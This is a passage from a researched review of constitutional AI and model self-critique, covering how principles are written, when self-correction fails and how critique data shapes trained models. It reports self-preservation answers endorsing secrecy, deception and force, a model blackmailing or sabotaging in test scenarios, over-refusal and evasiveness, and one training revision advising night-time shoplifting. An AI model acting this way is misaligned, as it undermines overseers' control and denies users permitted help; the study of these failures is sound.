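Bohnet and colleagues tested this on Blocksworld and found that adding eight worked critiques made practically no difference. With 1,000 puzzles, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the test could have missed an effect of two or three points in either direction. It would not have missed one as large as the 22-point drop they saw when they cut the instruction down to a general request. The full instruction was so complete that the examples could add very little, and they might matter more in critiques about harm.

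## How much depends on who writes the critique instruction?

Anyone who knows the rules of Blocksworld would write much the same critique instruction for it. But two careful people could write quite different instructions for judging harm or helpfulness, and an author can also be vague and let the model fill in the details. Most research on this question is about the principles an AI labeller uses to choose between two answers, so it provides only indirect evidence about written critiques.

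### The good of humanity as a principle

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether one broad principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a list of specific ones. The models are now very old, but the experiment is still useful because its central comparison changed only the principles.

Kundu and colleagues were worried about models that expressed unwelcome desires. When a user asked a model trained only to be helpful what it would do if others might take away something essential to its survival, it suggested secrecy, deception and, if necessary, force. The researchers chose five traits of this kind, including a stated desire for power and an insistence on the model's own identity, and wrote four principles against each. They also wrote nine general principles, including one about which answer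 someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer.

A small model wrote pairs of answers to questions about the five traits. An AI labeller with 175 billion weights then chose the better answer in each pair, using a principle drawn at random, and the researchers trained a preference model on its choices. They did this once with the specific principles and once with the general ones, using the same questions and answers. The labeller's prompt contained few-shot examples both times, so the experiment doesn't show how well a general principle works without them.

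The preference models then scored a safe and a risky answer to about 1,000 new questions on each of nine related traits. One question asked whether the model would say it ought to shape the political and economic world to serve its goals. The specific principles did slightly better on average than the general ones, which were nearly as good on some traits. The general principles did worst on self-identity, where they led to the safe answer only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Kundu and colleagues suggest this trait has a weaker connection to the good of humanity.

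The general principles did better, however, on ordinary harmful content, which the specific principles did not cover. This test used 500 pairs of answers where four crowdworkers had agreed which was less harmful. Together, the results are good evidence of a trade-off: principles written for particular faults judge those faults more accurately but generalise less well to others.

When the researchers used a broader set of 97,706 questions, a preference model trained with the general principles even beat one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harm. But the two models had different training questions, so the principles may not explain the whole difference. The general principles worked well only when the preference model had 175 billion weights. A model with 52 billion weights learned much less about the traits from the same choices.

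*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a test of robot behaviour that draws on science fiction, credits Anthropic with a "very effective" one-line constitution, "Do what is best for humanity." But the labeller received one of nine longer principles instead of that line, and three of the nine are about an AI putting humanity above its own interests or desires. That nearly describes the traits in the test, so the general principles were less general than the one-line constitution.

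Kundu and colleagues also trained assistants on the general principles. When the training included human judgements of helpfulness, crowdworkers rated the assistant nearly as harmless as one trained with Constitutional AI's own principles, and the assistant expressed less interest in power than that one did. Without the helpfulness data, the assistant became evasive after about 250 steps of reinforcement learning.

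Both assistants also became reluctant to express opinions. When asked whether it would say that we should welcome immigrants, the more helpful one replied that AI systems should leave such matters to people. None of the nine principles mentions politics or opinions. That rule may be sensible, but no author decided on it; it came from how the models interpreted and extended the principles.

### Fifty-eight principles or fifteen?

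In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested principles one at a time. They collected 185 principles from sources including Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a public consultation and psychological research on human values, and rewrote each to begin with "Choose the response that". A small model, Llama-3-8B, applied each principle to 1,800 pairs of answers that people had already compared. Every prompt contained the same three examples.

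The model's choices matched people's 57.8% of the time on average, not much better than guessing. Some of the vaguest principles did best. When the principle was simply to choose "the better answer", agreement on conversations about helpfulness reached 68.5%, ten points above the average for those conversations. The model may already have been fairly good at predicting what people find helpful, in which case a narrower principle would only have made its choices worse.

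Principles that describe what an answer should do matched people's choices more often than those that describe what it should avoid. Kyrychenko and colleagues report this as a 27% higher likelihood, but the figure is an odds ratio of 1.27. If principles about what to avoid matched people's choices 55% of the time, their odds of matching would be 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. Multiplying by 1.27 gives odds of about 1.55, which correspond to a match rate of 61%, about six percentage points higher.

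The researchers then looked for a smaller constitution. They applied Anthropic's 58 principles to 300 conversations about harm and built a network that linked principles whose choices tended to match people's on the same conversations. Software removed duplicate principles and kept those that were well connected and reliably fell into the same group. This left 15 principles, four of which are about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or less wealthy cultures. A human editor would probably have treated some of those four as duplicates.

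Finally, they trained one model with all 58 principles and another with the 15. The principles determined which of two existing answers the model should learn to prefer, and neither model wrote critiques or revisions. The scores were:

| Test | Before training | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training); higher is better | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
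| Exaggerated safety, such as refusing harmless requests; lower is better | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| Resisting misuse; higher is better | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| General knowledge (MMLU); higher is better | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| School maths (GSM8K); higher is better | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

The shorter constitution did at least about as well as the full one, and clearly better on jailbreaks. But the researchers trained only one model with each constitution, and they didn't train one with 15 randomly chosen principles for comparison. The selection method may therefore have contributed little, especially since Bai and colleagues found that the number of principles had no significant effect on harmlessness.

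### Did the models follow their principles?

Kyrychenko and colleagues also checked whether training made the models follow each principle. For each of 300 questions, Llama-3-8B compared a trained model's answer with the original model's and chose the one that better fitted the principle. A win rate of 0.5 would mean no change.

Both trained models did well on several specific principles about things to avoid. The model trained with 58 principles had a win rate of 0.627 on avoiding threats and aggression and 0.620 on not giving the impression of medical authority. The same model did badly on more abstract, positive principles, such as respect for human rights (0.343) and putting humanity's good before the assistant's interests (0.247). Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models handle clear rules about actions better than ideals that need interpretation.

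That may be right, but the pattern has exceptions. The lowest score, 0.233, was for a principle the researchers had classed as negative, which asks for moral awareness *without* sounding condescending or condemnatory. A positive principle about content suitable for children scored 0.550. Across all the principles, the win rates were 0.455 and 0.459, so by this measure the trained models followed their constitutions slightly less well than the original model did.

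The judge's verdicts also depended strongly on how a principle was worded. Under one principle, the judge had to choose the "most harmless, helpful, and honest" response, and under another, "the most helpful, honest, and harmless" one. The three qualities are the same, yet the model trained with 58 principles had a win rate of 0.577 under one and 0.337 under the other. The model trained with 15 had win rates of 0.580 and 0.320. With 300 questions, the standard error of each rate is about 0.03, so chance is very unlikely to explain the differences.

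Perhaps the judge gave most weight to whichever quality came first. If training had made the models more cautious but less helpful, they would then win when "harmless" came first and lose when "helpful" did. This change in the models could also explain why they did well on avoiding aggression and badly on friendliness, whether or not positive principles are harder to follow. A stronger judge might well be less sensitive to word order, but an author who relies on a small model can't assume that two sentences with the same meaning will have the same effect.

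### A model that proposes its own principles

In *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement*, researchers at IBM had small models propose the principles themselves. Each training question comes with a reference answer, y\*, which in much of the data is an answer that people had preferred. With z for the principle, and the other symbols as before, the model carries out these steps:

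- principle: z = M(p_principle, x, y₀, y\*)
- critique: c = M(p_critique, x, y₀, z)
- revision: y₁ = M(p_revise, x, y₀, z, c)

The model sees the reference answer only when it proposes a principle, so that it can't copy the answer into its revision. It proposes up to 16 principles for each question and writes a critique and revision for each. None of the three prompts contains a worked example.

Software measures how closely each revision matches the wording of the reference answer. It keeps the closest revision if it improves on the first answer, and otherwise discards the question. The model then trains on the first answer, the principle and the revision, but not the critique. The researchers repeated the process four times, with 50,000 questions in the first round and 10,000 new ones in each later round. After training, the model answers a question, names a principle and revises its answer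 without a reference answer or a critique request.

The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following in which an AI judge compares each answer with another model's:

| Model | First answer (%) | Generic self-critique, no training (%) | Trained to revise without naming a principle (%) | Trained to name a principle and revise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.9 | 26.1 | 31.8 | 33.4 |
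| Granite-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 31.7 | 35.6 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.4 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 40.2 |

Naming a principle added 1.6 to 2.8 points. The generic self-critique did much worse, but that model had no extra training, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the request's wording. The researchers also did not compare the models' principles with a hand-written constitution. They tested instruction following and general quality, so the results don't show whether a model could write good principles about harm.

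The process produced thousands of principles. The researchers used software to group similar ones and keep the most central one in each group, which left between 29 and 49 per model and had little effect on performance. The lists mostly concern style. The most common principles in Llama's and Granite's lists were about being clear and concise and showing empathy. Others reflect topics that happened to be in the training data, such as Granite's "Recipe Variety" and its principle about a pet's natural habitat.

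One of Llama's principles is to give "a plausible yet incomplete answer or an educated guess" when direct information isn't available. Many developers would not want a model to learn this, but because the principle is written down, a reviewer can remove it and every training example that uses it. *Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* recommends this kind of review before each round of training. Checking a list of principles takes much less work than writing one, though a reviewer is more likely to notice a bad principle than a missing one.

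### Principles from people's reasons

Another way to write principles is to infer them from people's choices between answers. *Beyond Preferences* explains why this can go wrong. A user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and both answers politely ask what that means. A rater prefers the longer answer because the shorter one, which asks the user to rephrase "in English", seems dismissive. But a model might infer from this choice that answers should be more detailed.

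The method in *Beyond Preferences*, published in January 2026, therefore starts with what people wrote. It uses raters' explanations of their choices, as well as survey answers about how AI should behave in general. The steps are:

1. A language model rewrites each statement as one or more general principles. From a survey answer that asked for friendly conversation, no unethical responses and a memory of past chats, it extracted three.
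2. Software groups similar principles. For the survey answers, it uses a method designed to keep different groups of opinion represented.
3. A language model summarises the most central principles in each group.
4. Software scores the summaries and keeps the best. Principles from raters' explanations score well if they predict people's choices, and those from the survey score well if they are close to the centre of opinion.

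Scoring the survey principles could partly undo the grouping step, since an unusual view might be kept as a group and then rejected for being far from the centre.

The survey answers matter because feedback on ordinary conversations rarely mentions things that models already do well or dangers that seldom come up. Raters' explanations were mostly about whether an answer was direct and correct, whereas survey respondents wrote more about privacy, fairness and safety. The IBM method's principles could have the same gaps, because they come from differences between a model's answers and the reference answers.

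People preferred the resulting constitution to one that a model had inferred from choices alone, for their own use and for governing AI more widely. They also found it more coherent and morally grounded. When the researchers trained models on the two constitutions, benchmark scores hardly differed, but the model trained on the preferred constitution emphasized ethics and safety more in its answers. This comparison doesn't include a hand-written constitution either, so it can't show whether the method works better than having a few researchers write 16 principles ad hoc.

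Users can also write principles directly, but they find it difficult. In *ConstitutionMaker*, Petridis, Wedin and colleagues (2023) watched eight people at a large technology company write rules for chatbots. The participants often knew they disliked an answer without knowing how to turn that into a rule. Rules generally worked better if they specified what should happen and when, as in one telling the chatbot to introduce itself at the start of the conversation.

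Petridis and colleagues built a tool that turns a user's praise, criticism or rewriting of an answer into a principle. In a study with 14 people, those working without the tool often wrote principles that were too vague, and they wrote them only when the chatbot behaved quite differently from what they expected. With the tool, they wrote more principles, some of which were too specific. People sometimes wrote conflicting principles both with and without the tool.

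### Who chooses the standard when nobody writes it down?

A critique instruction has the same effect on a model whether an expert, a user or another model wrote it. The author still matters because different authors write different instructions, and because people may reasonably want a say in the standards that a widely used model applies.

A written standard lets people see what they are being asked to accept. Someone who thinks a constitution neglects privacy can point to the gap and propose a sentence to fill it. A written standard can also require behavior that a model wouldn't show by default, though the instruction has to be clear enough. When Bell and colleagues tried Self-Refine's prompts on unusual constitutions, the model sometimes went back to judging helpfulness and harmlessness.

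But a readable standard doesn't guarantee predictable behaviour. Kundu and colleagues call it "a potentially huge problem" that their general principles leave AI systems to decide what is good for humanity. They expect a model's interpretation to depend on the culture, language and era of its training text. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the resulting biases may be hard to detect before the model is in use. Specific principles reduce this problem but still need interpretation. The two orderings of "helpful, honest, and harmless" suggest that this interpretation can depend on details an author wouldn't think about.

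A request to find problems with an answer leaves even more to the model, which has to rely on standards from its training. People shaped those standards too. The developer selected the training data, hired the raters and wrote their guidelines. For Constitutional AI, for instance, the developer told raters to prefer open objections to evasion. A user who asks a model with that training to criticise its answer may get a critique that reflects this preference, without knowing that anyone chose it.

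Who writes the critique instruction hardly matters for arithmetic, since Valerie's family has the same total income by anyone's standard. It matters much more for advice about politics or medicine, where people disagree about what a good answer should include. Even there, a generic request can work better than a poor list of criteria. For example, judgments based on the vague principle about "the better answer" matched people's judgments more often than those based on most specific principles.

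A developer could combine the two by listing the faults that matter most and then asking for any other serious problem. The developer could also have the model name the standard it is applying, as the IBM models do, so that people can at least see it and object.

However, the stated principle may not be what improved the answer. In one of the IBM examples, a user asks for a serious rewrite of a passage about inflation forecasts that avoids alarmism and includes the words "ink" and "memoirs". Granite's first answer leaves out both words. It then names the principle "Urgency and Action Steps", and its revision adds the missing words, which are unrelated to urgency. The revision also calls the issue "a matter of utmost urgency", which is alarmist. Someone who read only the list of principles would not learn that the revision had added the missing words, or that the principle had made the tone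 worse.

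## When does a model fail to find its own faults?

Self-critique can fail in three ways. A model can miss a fault in its answer, notice the fault but leave it in place, or criticise a good answer and make it worse. An example that fixes one of these failures could easily worsen another, so it helps to look at them separately.

A small change to the earlier formula for accuracy does this. Suppose that a model gets a share a of its first answers right and spoils a share s of those. It notices a share d of the faults in its other answers, and fixes a share r of the faults it notices. Its final accuracy is then:

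a + (1 − a)dr − as

Self-critique helps only if s is smaller than (1 − a)dr/a, where a is the share of first answers that are right, s is the share of those that the model spoils, and dr is the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Suppose a model fixes a third of its wrong answers. If half of its first answers are right, it can spoil up to a third of them without lowering its accuracy. If 95% are right, it can spoil less than 2%. Needless criticism therefore does the most damage when a model is already good at the task. It does much less damage on prompts written to provoke harmful answers, like those in Constitutional AI, because many of the first answers do need fixing.

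### Good answers that become wrong

In 2023, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 review and revise their answers for two rounds. Without an answer key, every model scored lower after the two rounds than before them on every test. All four models are long out of date.

A model that is usually right can lower its score by spoiling even a small share of its right answers. On GSM8K, GPT-4 got 191 of 200 questions right at first, but only 178 after two rounds of self-critique. With the answer key protecting its right answers, it fixed 4 of its 9 mistakes. If it fixed about as many without the key, it must have changed about 17 right answers to wrong ones, or 9% of them. Anything above about 2% would have lowered its score.

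In one math problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that he spends $75 in 30 days, but switched to a wrong answer when asked to find problems with its answer. Self-correction did much more harm on CommonSenseQA, where GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. Huang and colleagues point out that the wrong options in this test are often somewhat relevant to the question, so a model looking for problems can easily find a reason to switch.

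A model can correct its answer even when its critique is wrong. In another problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags for each of 16 invited guests, because a quarter of them won't come, and each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 got $18 because it subtracted the absent guests and then multiplied by 0.75, which counts them twice. Its critique misidentified the error as the figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest, which the question gives. The revision still reached the right answer, $24.

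Huang and colleagues also varied the critique request. None of these three versions assumes that the answer is wrong, and none comes with examples. The table shows accuracy after one round, on 200 questions from each test:

| Critique request | GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K (%) | GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA (%) | Llama 2, GSM8K (%) | Llama 2, CommonSenseQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 91.5 | 84.0 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
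| The answer may be right or wrong; report any serious problems | 88.0 | 81.5 | 43.5 | 37.5 |
| Decide whether the answer is correct; if not, find the problems | 90.0 | 74.5 | 46.5 | 26.0 |
| Verify whether the answer is correct and explain | 91.0 | 81.5 | 58.0 | 24.0 |

Llama 2's maths score varied by 14.5 points depending on how the critique request was worded, and the wording that lowered that score the least lowered its score on common-sense questions the most. Removing exemplars doesn't make critique robust if the wording of the instruction matters this much. GPT-4-Turbo's scores varied less, and most of the differences between them could be due to chance.

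Constitutional AI's prompt contains two examples of good answers left unchanged, an obvious remedy for needless criticism that Huang and colleagues did not try. Evidence from AI judges suggests that it would work, but with a drawback. Mostly approving examples, like those that made Ahmad and colleagues' judge too lenient, would probably lower both s and d. That is probably worthwhile for a model that is right 95% of the time, but not for one answering provocative prompts.

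### Faults that a better first prompt would prevent

By 2024, researchers had reported many successes and failures in self-correction. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed work published up to May of that year and concluded that no major study had shown a model correcting itself on general tasks with only its own prompted critiques. They thought the experiments behind the apparent successes were unfair. Some methods, including RCI, used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Others gave the model a worse prompt for its first answer than for its critique.

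Huang and colleagues found a clear case of a poor first prompt in Self-Refine. The task was to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts. The model was not clearly told to use all of them in the first prompt, but it checked for missing ones in the critique step. In the original results, self-critique raised the share of concepts covered from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues rewrote the first prompt to request all the concepts, a version of GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% before any critique, and self-critique then lowered this to 75.1%.

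Examples in the prompt can create the same false impression. Kamoi and colleagues point out that some of Self-Refine's prompts for the first answer contained wrongly labeled examples, while its critique prompts were sound. This made the critique step look better than it was.

Kamoi and colleagues make a similar complaint about Constitutional AI, that the model wasn't asked to be harmless when it wrote its first answers. This is a fair objection to treating the revisions as proof that the model can find faults in its best work, since Ganguli and colleagues had shown that a single sentence before the answer can prevent a lot of bias. The objection matters less for Constitutional AI's purpose, which was to produce training data, because the revisions only had to be good enough to learn from.

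According to the survey, models could usually revise an answer when they received reliable feedback, but they struggled to produce such feedback in their own critiques. The exceptions were tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name separately. Blocksworld plans also fit this description, because a model can check them move by move.

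Kamoi and colleagues also note that most of the studies used very simple critique prompts, and they suggest adding human-written criteria. The later Blocksworld results support this suggestion, since the detailed instruction helped far more than the worked critiques did. When a model misses faults, it seems better to improve the instruction before adding worked critiques, at least for tasks with a complete set of rules.

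### Do reasoning models find more faults?

A model can correctly judge that an answer is wrong without knowing why. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, asked graduate students in science and engineering to examine a model's critiques of 100 maths solutions. The model correctly judged whether a solution was right 81% of the time, but in about a third of those cases the critique was still poor, for instance because it identified the wrong error.

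Tang and colleagues therefore judged critiques by the corrected solutions they led to. This isn't a perfect measure either, as Christina's gift bags show. Their critique prompt contains no worked examples, but its instruction is detailed. The model has to check each step until it finds an error, then correct the solution from there. If it finds no error, it has to conclude that the solution is right. The prompt also presents the solution as a student's, even when the model wrote it.

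The researchers tested five ordinary models and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, on eight sets of questions. On average, self-critique lowered the ordinary models' scores by 1.8 to 5.1 points and raised o1-mini's by 3.3. The table compares o1-mini with GPT-4o, one of the ordinary models:

| Test | GPT-4o, first answer (%) | GPT-4o, after self-critique (%) | o1-mini, first answer (%) | o1-mini, after self-critique (%) |
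|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 92.4 | 89.4 | 68.1 | 87.5 |
| College Math | 41.6 | 40.5 | 20.1 | 44.1 |
| GSM8K | 94.9 | 93.4 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| MATH | 76.5 | 74.6 | 81.3 | 91.4 |
| Minerva Math | 33.0 | 30.7 | 28.4 | 41.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 36.3 | 37.1 | 49.4 | 55.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 34.2 | 24.2 | 56.3 | 33.2 |
| MMLU-STEM | 59.9 | 42.5 | 81.8 | 53.8 |

o1-mini's average gain depends on ARC and College Math, where its first answers scored more than 20 points below GPT-4o's. That is odd for a model that did better than GPT-4o on harder maths. Some of those first answers may have been right but in a form that the scoring software didn't accept, in which case the critique step only tidied them up. Without these two tests, self-critique lowered o1-mini's average by 2.9 points.

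Still, o1-mini improved on the other four maths tests by 4.8 to 12.6 points, while GPT-4o's scores hardly changed. This is reasonable evidence that a reasoning model can find mistakes in its own maths without examples.

The large drops on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-STEM are harder to explain. Tang and colleagues suggest that critique in specialised subjects requires deep expertise, but o1-mini's first answers were right on 81.8% of the MMLU-STEM questions, so it had most of the knowledge it needed. The critique prompt calls every question a maths problem, which probably hurt critiques of science answers. Exemplars from each subject might fix this, but so might slightly rewording the instruction, and RealCritic tests neither change.

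The same models did better at correcting other models' solutions. Half of those solutions were right to begin with, and critique raised the share to between 55% and 61% for the ordinary models and 66% for o1-mini. This doesn't prove that models are especially bad at finding their own mistakes, because these solutions included many more wrong answers to fix and fewer right ones to spoil than most of the models' own work.

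Much newer models still produce work with many faults. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test based on regular tasks at the research group Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The graders apply the standards that Epoch expects of people. In October 2026, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the successors to those two, and none met the standard. The scores are for the work itself, so they don't show whether the models would have found its faults if asked.

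This is the opposite of what happened to Terry's yogurts. A request to find problems pushes a model towards criticism, but a model that has to decide whether its work is finished, or whose work is better, may criticise too little. If it writes a weak report because it doesn't know what a strong one looks like, asking it to be stricter won't help much. A worked comparison in which the human version wins, with the reasons written out, might teach the model the standard it was missing, or might just teach it to prefer answers that resemble the winner.

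### Missed harms and added warnings

A model may find harm easier to detect than faulty reasoning. Huang and colleagues accepted this, noting that models can often tell whether an answer is inappropriate. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* is a useful test of this because it examines where the self-critique loop broke down.

The study used four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, after removing their tendency to refuse harmful requests. Each model answered 90 prompts from HarmBench, a collection of such requests, with 15 from each of six categories. It then criticised and revised its answers without seeing any examples. Harm fell most in the two models based on Meta's Llama, which were Llama 3.1 and R1-Llama. DeepSeek made R1-Llama, a reasoning model, by training a Llama model on R1's output. In several categories, R1-Llama's revisions contained no harmful content.

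Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 improved much less, mainly because their critiques missed the harm. Some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer, which could have made it more dangerous. A generic request would carry the same risk for the wifi question, but these models were asked specifically about harm.

The models still had much of the relevant knowledge. After the change to its refusals, Qwen2.5 still answered 82% of multiple-choice questions about illegal activities correctly. But when asked directly whether a described action was wrong, it almost always answered no, and its score on that test fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Exemplars are good at showing a model what kind of answer to give, so they might well help it use what it knows. Asking a multiple-choice question about harm before the critique might also help.

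Removing the refusals hardly changed the Llama models' scores on general tests, but it clearly lowered Qwen2.5's and, to a lesser extent, Gemma-2's. The harms that Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 missed may therefore be a side effect of the removal, and they are poor evidence about the ordinary versions of these models.

Llama 3.1 failed in a different way. It often recognised the harm, but its revision added a warning and kept the harmful content. The critique in Constitutional AI's arson exemplar faults a response for almost the same thing, a warning added as an afterthought. The study's revision request already told the model to refuse if the question itself was harmful. Since that instruction was not enough, this is one of the better cases for adding an exemplar. Testing it would require only rerunning the same 90 prompts with the arson example added, but the study did not do this.

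While testing prompts, the researchers found a way to reduce needless criticism without examples. When they listed the kinds of harm and asked the model to recommend a refusal only "if necessary", it stopped flagging and changing harmless answers. They give no figures for this, so we can't tell how large the effect was or whether it also made the model miss more harm.

### Can a model remove a fault without recognising it?

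Some researchers think that when a model makes its text less toxic or less biased on request, the improvement is superficial, while others have found systematic changes inside the model. Guangliang Liu is the lead author of papers supporting both views, which are easier to reconcile than the papers' titles suggest.

The claim that self-correction is superficial comes from Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*. They read Mistral-7B's repeated revisions of 300 pieces of text. In 87% of cases, the revisions followed a similar pattern, with the model tending to keep the toxic phrase and add harmless text after it. One text reported that the footballer Hope Solo had called the Swedish team "a bunch of cowards". The second version added that many people had found the remark toxic and that Solo had apologised. The third still contained the insult and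 added a sentence about the effect on her sport.

They also looked at the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They measured toxicity by training a simple classifier and checking how closely the hidden states aligned with the direction the classifier had learned. Requests for correction barely changed this measure, which stayed between about 0.98 and 1.03 on a scale from 0 to 2.

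The revisions are better evidence than the hidden states. A model has to represent toxicity in some way to recognise it, so traces of toxicity in its hidden states don't show that it failed to notice the problem. In a related test on bias, the instruction included the correct answer and the model got every question right, but its hidden states still resembled those for biased statements. Because the hidden states hardly responded even to a perfect score, they are weak evidence of whether a correction was genuine.

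In *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested recognition more directly by showing a model two of its own versions of a text and asking which was less toxic. Mistral-7B answered correctly less often than it had succeeded in making its texts less toxic. The model also had to name the stereotyped group in questions about stereotypes. It did worse at this for four of six kinds of bias when the self-correction conversation was added to the prompt. They report similar results for two other small models, including R1-Llama.

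They conclude that these models can correct themselves without being sensitive to the moral difference between their answers. This is plausible, but their comparison is a little unfair because they picked the two versions at random from the same series of revisions, so some pairs may have been almost equally toxic. Choosing between two nearly identical texts is harder than noticing that the first draft contained an insult.

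On the other side, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs*, argue that repeated instructions work by making the model less uncertain. For open-ended writing they measured semantic entropy, which depends on how much a model's possible answers differ in meaning. If p(m) is the probability of an answer with meaning m, then:

H = −Σ p(m) ln p(m), summed over the meanings m

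H is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing, and about 0.69 if they split equally between two meanings. In a model with 7 billion weights, uncertainty generally fell over successive rounds. The gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy also narrowed, and levelled off after about six rounds of making text less toxic.

But each new prompt contained all the model's previous answers, so the model may have become more certain partly by repeating itself. A model can also be certain of a bad answer, so lower uncertainty is compatible with the Hope Solo example, where the text stopped changing but still contained the insult.

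The strongest evidence of a real internal change comes from the study in which Lee and colleagues asked six small models to make toxic sentences respectful. They compared two directions in the models' hidden states, where h is the average hidden state for a set of texts:

- shift caused by the request: h(revised answers) − h(first answers)
- steering vector: h(non-toxic texts) − h(toxic texts)

The two directions aligned far more closely than expected by chance, and more closely than when the request was only to be more concise. This held even when the steering vector came from a different collection of texts. The researchers then added the average shift to the models' hidden states without including the request in the prompt. In all six models, this reduced toxicity more than the request had, though the reported results use the best setting found for each model. Because the researchers changed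 the hidden states directly, this result is evidence of cause and effect, unlike the fall in uncertainty.

If a revision request works by steering the model towards respectful language, it steers in much the same way whatever was wrong with the sentence, so the model doesn't need to find a fault first. That would explain how a model can improve its text while being poor at comparing versions of it. It might also explain why the largest model in Constitutional AI revised about as well without a written critique.

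An example of a respectful revision could have a similar effect, but it may add little. When Lee and colleagues removed an explicit ban on hate speech, personal attacks and profanity from their request, Qwen2.5-7B's toxicity after one revision was 0.194, compared with 0.191 for the full request. The ban mattered more for a smaller Qwen model, which scored 0.351 without it and 0.244 with it. None of the four studies tested whether worked critiques help a model identify the faults it is correcting.

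Recognising the fault matters more when the harm lies in the content. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the toxicity score fell from 0.975 to 0.001, although the revised sentence still began with the narrator punching someone's "child-sized temples". Polite, working instructions for getting into a neighbour's wifi would also receive a low toxicity score.

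## Does the difference last once the critiques are used for training?

When a developer trains a model on revised answers, the training data are pairs (x, y₁), and any exemplars appear only in the prompts that produced y₁. They can therefore influence the model only through the revisions. If the revisions would have been the same without the exemplars, the exemplars make no difference to the trained model. Otherwise, the model can carry the difference into every conversation it has. A developer could get a first idea of the effect before training by generating a few hundred revisions with exemplars and a few hundred without, then comparing them.

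Text that developers delete before training can still greatly affect the trained model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant behaved well in similar scenarios reduced the rate only to 15%.

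The researchers then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction in the prompt. The best version asked the model to admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted this instruction before training, and the rate still fell to about 3%. The assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but it reasoned openly about its values more often in the second.

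The deleted text was an instruction, but exemplars could have a lasting effect in the same way. They could change the style and coverage of the revisions, or introduce mistakes that the new model copies.

### Style and coverage

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares three ways of answering a harmful request: a statement of refusal, the reasons for refusing, or both. Models trained on answers containing only the reasons were less likely to refuse harmless requests that merely sounded harmful. The researchers found the same pattern when they used such answers as examples in a prompt instead of training on them. So the style of a few examples can change a model's behavior in the same direction as the style of a training set.

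Coverage matters because the new model is trained to imitate every revision, including those in which the critic missed a fault. In the invented illustration used earlier, adding three exemplars about obvious crimes would leave about 780 of 1,000 subtly harmful answers uncorrected in the training data, instead of 500.

### A recipe that kept its exemplars

Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), an early open recipe, used few-shot exemplars to show its model how to go straight to the revised answer. Mistral 7B Instruct, a small model, wrote the critiques and revisions, and it sometimes began a revision with a phrase like "sure, here is a revised response". A user can ignore such a phrase, but a model trained on thousands of these revisions may learn to begin its own answers that way.

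The developers generated their own exemplars because their model was so different from Anthropic's. In one exemplar, a user asks for ideas to prank a boss. The critique is that asking for ideas to create fake documents encourages dishonesty, but the user hadn't asked for fake documents. In the revision, the assistant explains why several pranks would be harmful and suggests no harmless ones. A model that copied this exemplar would be safe but rather preachy.

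They then trained the pretrained version of Mistral 7B on the revisions and on Ultrachat, a large set of ordinary helpful conversations. In a second stage, they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate preference model. Each pair was a revision and the first answer it replaced.

The resulting model avoided undesirable answers on all ten provocative prompts, while a model without the constitutional data avoided them on five. With a jailbreak added, the counts fell to five and one. Ten prompts is a very small sample, and one of them asked for pranks to play at school, which is close to the exemplar.

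Adding 15% of the constitutional data did not make the model less helpful. Its score after the first stage rose from about 6.25 to 6.38 on MT-Bench, which rates two-turn conversations out of 10. Hugging Face thought this was probably because Mistral 7B Instruct, which wrote the revisions, was already a strong model.

The same recipe includes a sarcastic variant, modelled on xAI's chatbot Grok. The developers changed two revision requests to ask for sarcasm or humour and supplied exemplars in that tone, including a revision that begins "Oh honey". The resulting data were funny but not always safe. When a user asked whether morning or night was better for stealing from a convenience store, the revision mocked the plan and warned about getting caught, but also recommended night because fewer people would be around. A model trained on this revision would learn the criminal advice along with the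 joke. Because the developers used both the requests and the exemplars to set the tone, we can't tell how much each contributed.

### Emojis that became a habit

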